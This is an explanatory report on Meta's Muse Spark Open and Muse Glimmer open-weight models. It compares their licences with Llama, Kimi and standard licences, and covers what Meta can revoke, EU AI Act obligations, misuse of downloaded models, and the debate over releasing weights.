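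Users of Muse Spark Open can therefore expect to be at least one generation behind Meta's own customers. They also have no guarantee of a successor, since Meta has moved from open to closed models and partly back in about a year and a half.

### Five licences compared

Muse Glimmer is licensed under Apache 2.0. Like the MIT licence, Apache 2.0 allows anyone to use, change, sell and pass on the work if they keep the copyright and licence notices. It also requires people who pass on changed files to mark them as changed, and grants rights to any patents the contributors hold in the work.

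Muse Spark Open has its own licence, the Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms". The table compares this licence with Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), the two standard licences, and the modified MIT licence that Moonshot AI wrote for Kimi K2 in 2025. Moonshot also released Kimi K3 under a modified MIT licence, but the conditions of that licence may differ.

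| Licence | Who needs separate permission | Required label | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Nobody | None | None |
| Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer) | Nobody | None | None |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Nobody | "Kimi K2", for products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | None |
| Llama 3.2 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | "Built with Llama" | A long list, including military use |
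| Muse Model License | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have had over $20 million in revenue in 12 months | "Built with Muse Spark Open" | Military and critical infrastructure |

The Llama licence's limit of 700 million monthly active users affected very few companies. It applied only to those that had already passed the limit in the month before the release, so a start-up that grew past it later could keep using the model.

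The limit in the Muse licence is far lower and applies instead to hosting companies that sell access to Muse Spark Open, which need an agreement with Meta once they pass $20 million a year. An insurer that builds the model into its own claims software pays nothing, whatever its size. Moonshot's limit is $20 million a month, and a company that exceeds it only has to display the model's name.

This matters to small customers too, because few can run a model with 816 billion parameters themselves. Meta names seven companies that host the model, including Together AI, Groq and OpenRouter. If Meta charges large hosts a fee, they will probably pass it on to their customers. A host that can't agree terms with Meta would have to drop the model, which can't happen with a model under Apache 2.0.

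*Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, calling Glimmer's licence "markedly different from Llama". Brock also notes that Glimmer is not fully open source, since Meta released only the weights. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has no geographic limits, so European companies can use its image input. They can probably also use Muse Spark Open, because one of its hosts, Nebius, is Dutch, though Nebius may have a separate agreement with Meta.

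### What Meta can take back

Meta can stop publishing new versions at any time. It can also remove a model from its official download pages, but other people may have copies, and all five licences allow them to share those copies.

Permission to use the model is harder to withdraw. The Llama 3.2 licence lets Meta end the agreement if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The agreement also ends automatically if the user sues, claiming that Llama or its output infringes the user's own intellectual property. A picture agency that brought such a case over its photos would lose the right to use Llama 3.2. But the licence gives Meta no right to cancel simply because it has changed its mind. Apache 2.0 goes further and describes its copyright licence as "perpetual" and "irrevocable". A user who sues over patents in the work loses only the patent rights that the licence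 granted.

If Meta ends someone's permission to use a model, that person still has the file. Meta also can't see how people use a downloaded model, just as Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. The threat of a lawsuit deters large companies fairly well, because their lawyers check licences before a product goes on sale, but it has little effect on someone who is anonymous or abroad.

Meta has twice been unable to control who used its open-weight models. In February 2023 it gave the weights of the first LLaMA, a text model, to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but copies continued to circulate. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta answered that any such use was unauthorised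 and broke its published ban on military use. A few days later it announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Meta could thus choose which armies could use the model lawfully, but it had no way to stop others from using it.

A copy is only useful to someone who can run it, and running even large models is becoming easier. At 8 bits per parameter, Muse Spark Open takes up about 816 GB. Meta ran it on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each, and had it review video footage frame by frame. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes from memory per second, and each token requires reading about 42 GB of active weights. If the machines take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person, who can run the model without telling anyone else.

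### What the European AI Act asks of open models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which includes large vision-language models. It places duties on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Providers have four basic duties:

- Keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request.
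- Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content.

A provider is exempt from the first two obligations if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Qwen3.8-27B's Apache licence, for example, would not excuse Alibaba from publishing that summary.

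A model can easily lose the exemption because of a custom licence. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission lists conditions that disqualify a model, including non-commercial clauses, limits based on the number of users, and a requirement to buy a separate licence for certain commercial uses. Llama's 700 million limit is based on user numbers, and the hosting clause in the Muse licence looks like a separate-licence requirement. The rules are strict because the exemption is meant for models that anyone can freely study and build on, whereas a company that keeps some uses for paying customers is still running a business with the model and can afford the paperwork.

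Constantin argues that the exemption "is built around" Meta's split between open and closed models. That seems right for Muse Glimmer but probably wrong for Muse Spark Open, the model the article is about. Meta may have to produce the full documentation for Muse Spark Open despite publishing the weights.

### The most capable models

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are high enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of training computation is

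calculations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with 42 billion active parameters passes the threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens. Meta gives no token count for Muse Spark Open in its announcement, but it trained the much smaller Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, so Muse Spark Open could well be above the threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would pass it at 16 trillion.

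Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft has little purpose once anyone can download the weights. Reducing risks is harder for an open model than for a closed one, because the provider can't add a filter or a correction to copies already in use. The provider must therefore reduce them before release.

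The dates depend on when a model came out:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 4 |

The Muse models came out after the first date and had no transition period. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Meta has refused to sign the Commission's code of practice, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance, so it has to do so by other means. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order could close the official download page and stop European hosts from offering it, but it couldn't remove copies on private computers.

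### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a model may become the provider of a new one. According to the Commission's guidelines, this happens when fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If that figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the changes it made.

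Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near these limits. John Hancock's researchers trained each Qwen model on cheques for at most 14 hours on one A100, which can perform up to 312 trillion calculations a second. That is at most

312 × 10¹² × 14 × 3,600 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹

or about a two-thousandth of the lower limit. To reach it, the company would have to run the A100 at full speed for more than three years.

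A company can also become a provider without training a model. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the European market and another company builds it into a product sold there, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. Meta's Llama clause probably did not have this effect, because it expressly allowed Europeans to use such products. A company that builds on a model with a stricter exclusion could take on all of the developer's duties, including summarising training data it has no access to.

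These rules cover only the model. A bank that uses a fine-tuned model to decide who gets a loan has separate duties for that system, whether the model underneath is open or closed.

### Misuse of downloaded models

Muse Spark Open has to work without the filters on Meta's own services, so Meta added safety training before release. Meta says tests showed strong safeguards in every category it measured. However, anyone who has a model's weights can remove such safeguards by training the model further.

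The best-documented harm involves models that generate images rather than read them. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators made to produce deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many were intended for making sexual images without consent. The count shows that this kind of misuse is common, though it doesn't show how many pictures people made or shared, and one person may have downloaded many variants.

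The websites that host the variants retain some control. Most people found the variants on a few large sites, chiefly Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban made the variants harder to find but did not eliminate them. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

No comparable count exists for vision-language models. Their likely misuses are different, such as searching camera footage for a person or working out where someone took a photo. These uses leave no public specialised variants to count, because an ordinary model may need only a prompt. The lack of a count is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

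### Should developers release the weights?

In the August essay, Zuckerberg mainly argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Open weights increase competition, since several hosts can sell the same model and undercut each other. In July 2026, more than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to defend access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). Critics can reply that Meta keeps its best model closed and requires large hosts to negotiate with it. That is a good reason to question Meta's motives, but Muse Glimmer is still just as useful to a shop that wants to sort its photos.

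Research is another reason to publish the weights, since studies like those of LLaVA and Qwen require them. Suppliers could instead give selected researchers private access, but the suppliers would set the terms.

Open weights also protect users from losing access to a model, as GPT-4o's customers soon will, and from disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Both American and Chinese companies use this argument to promote their own models. Wang says most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American. Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin in October that open source was Europe's only route to independence. However, open weights provide that independence only for models already released, and Alibaba kept its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed.

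The argument against releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't take them back, so it has to foresee dangerous uses instead of blocking them as they appear. Supporters often answer that any one release adds little risk, because people can already download an equally good model. This is partly true of Muse Spark Open. In Meta's own comparison, Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, so withholding Meta's model would have done little to stop anyone who wanted help with harmful code.

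That answer is weaker for a model that is ahead of everything else available for download, and it can't justify every release in a series where each model is slightly more capable than the last. Meta's current practice is a reasonable compromise. It offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model for about two months before releasing the weights, which gave it some time to see how people misused the model. Two months may be too short to discover rare but serious misuse, and the delay helps only if Meta is willing to cancel a release when it finds such misuse.
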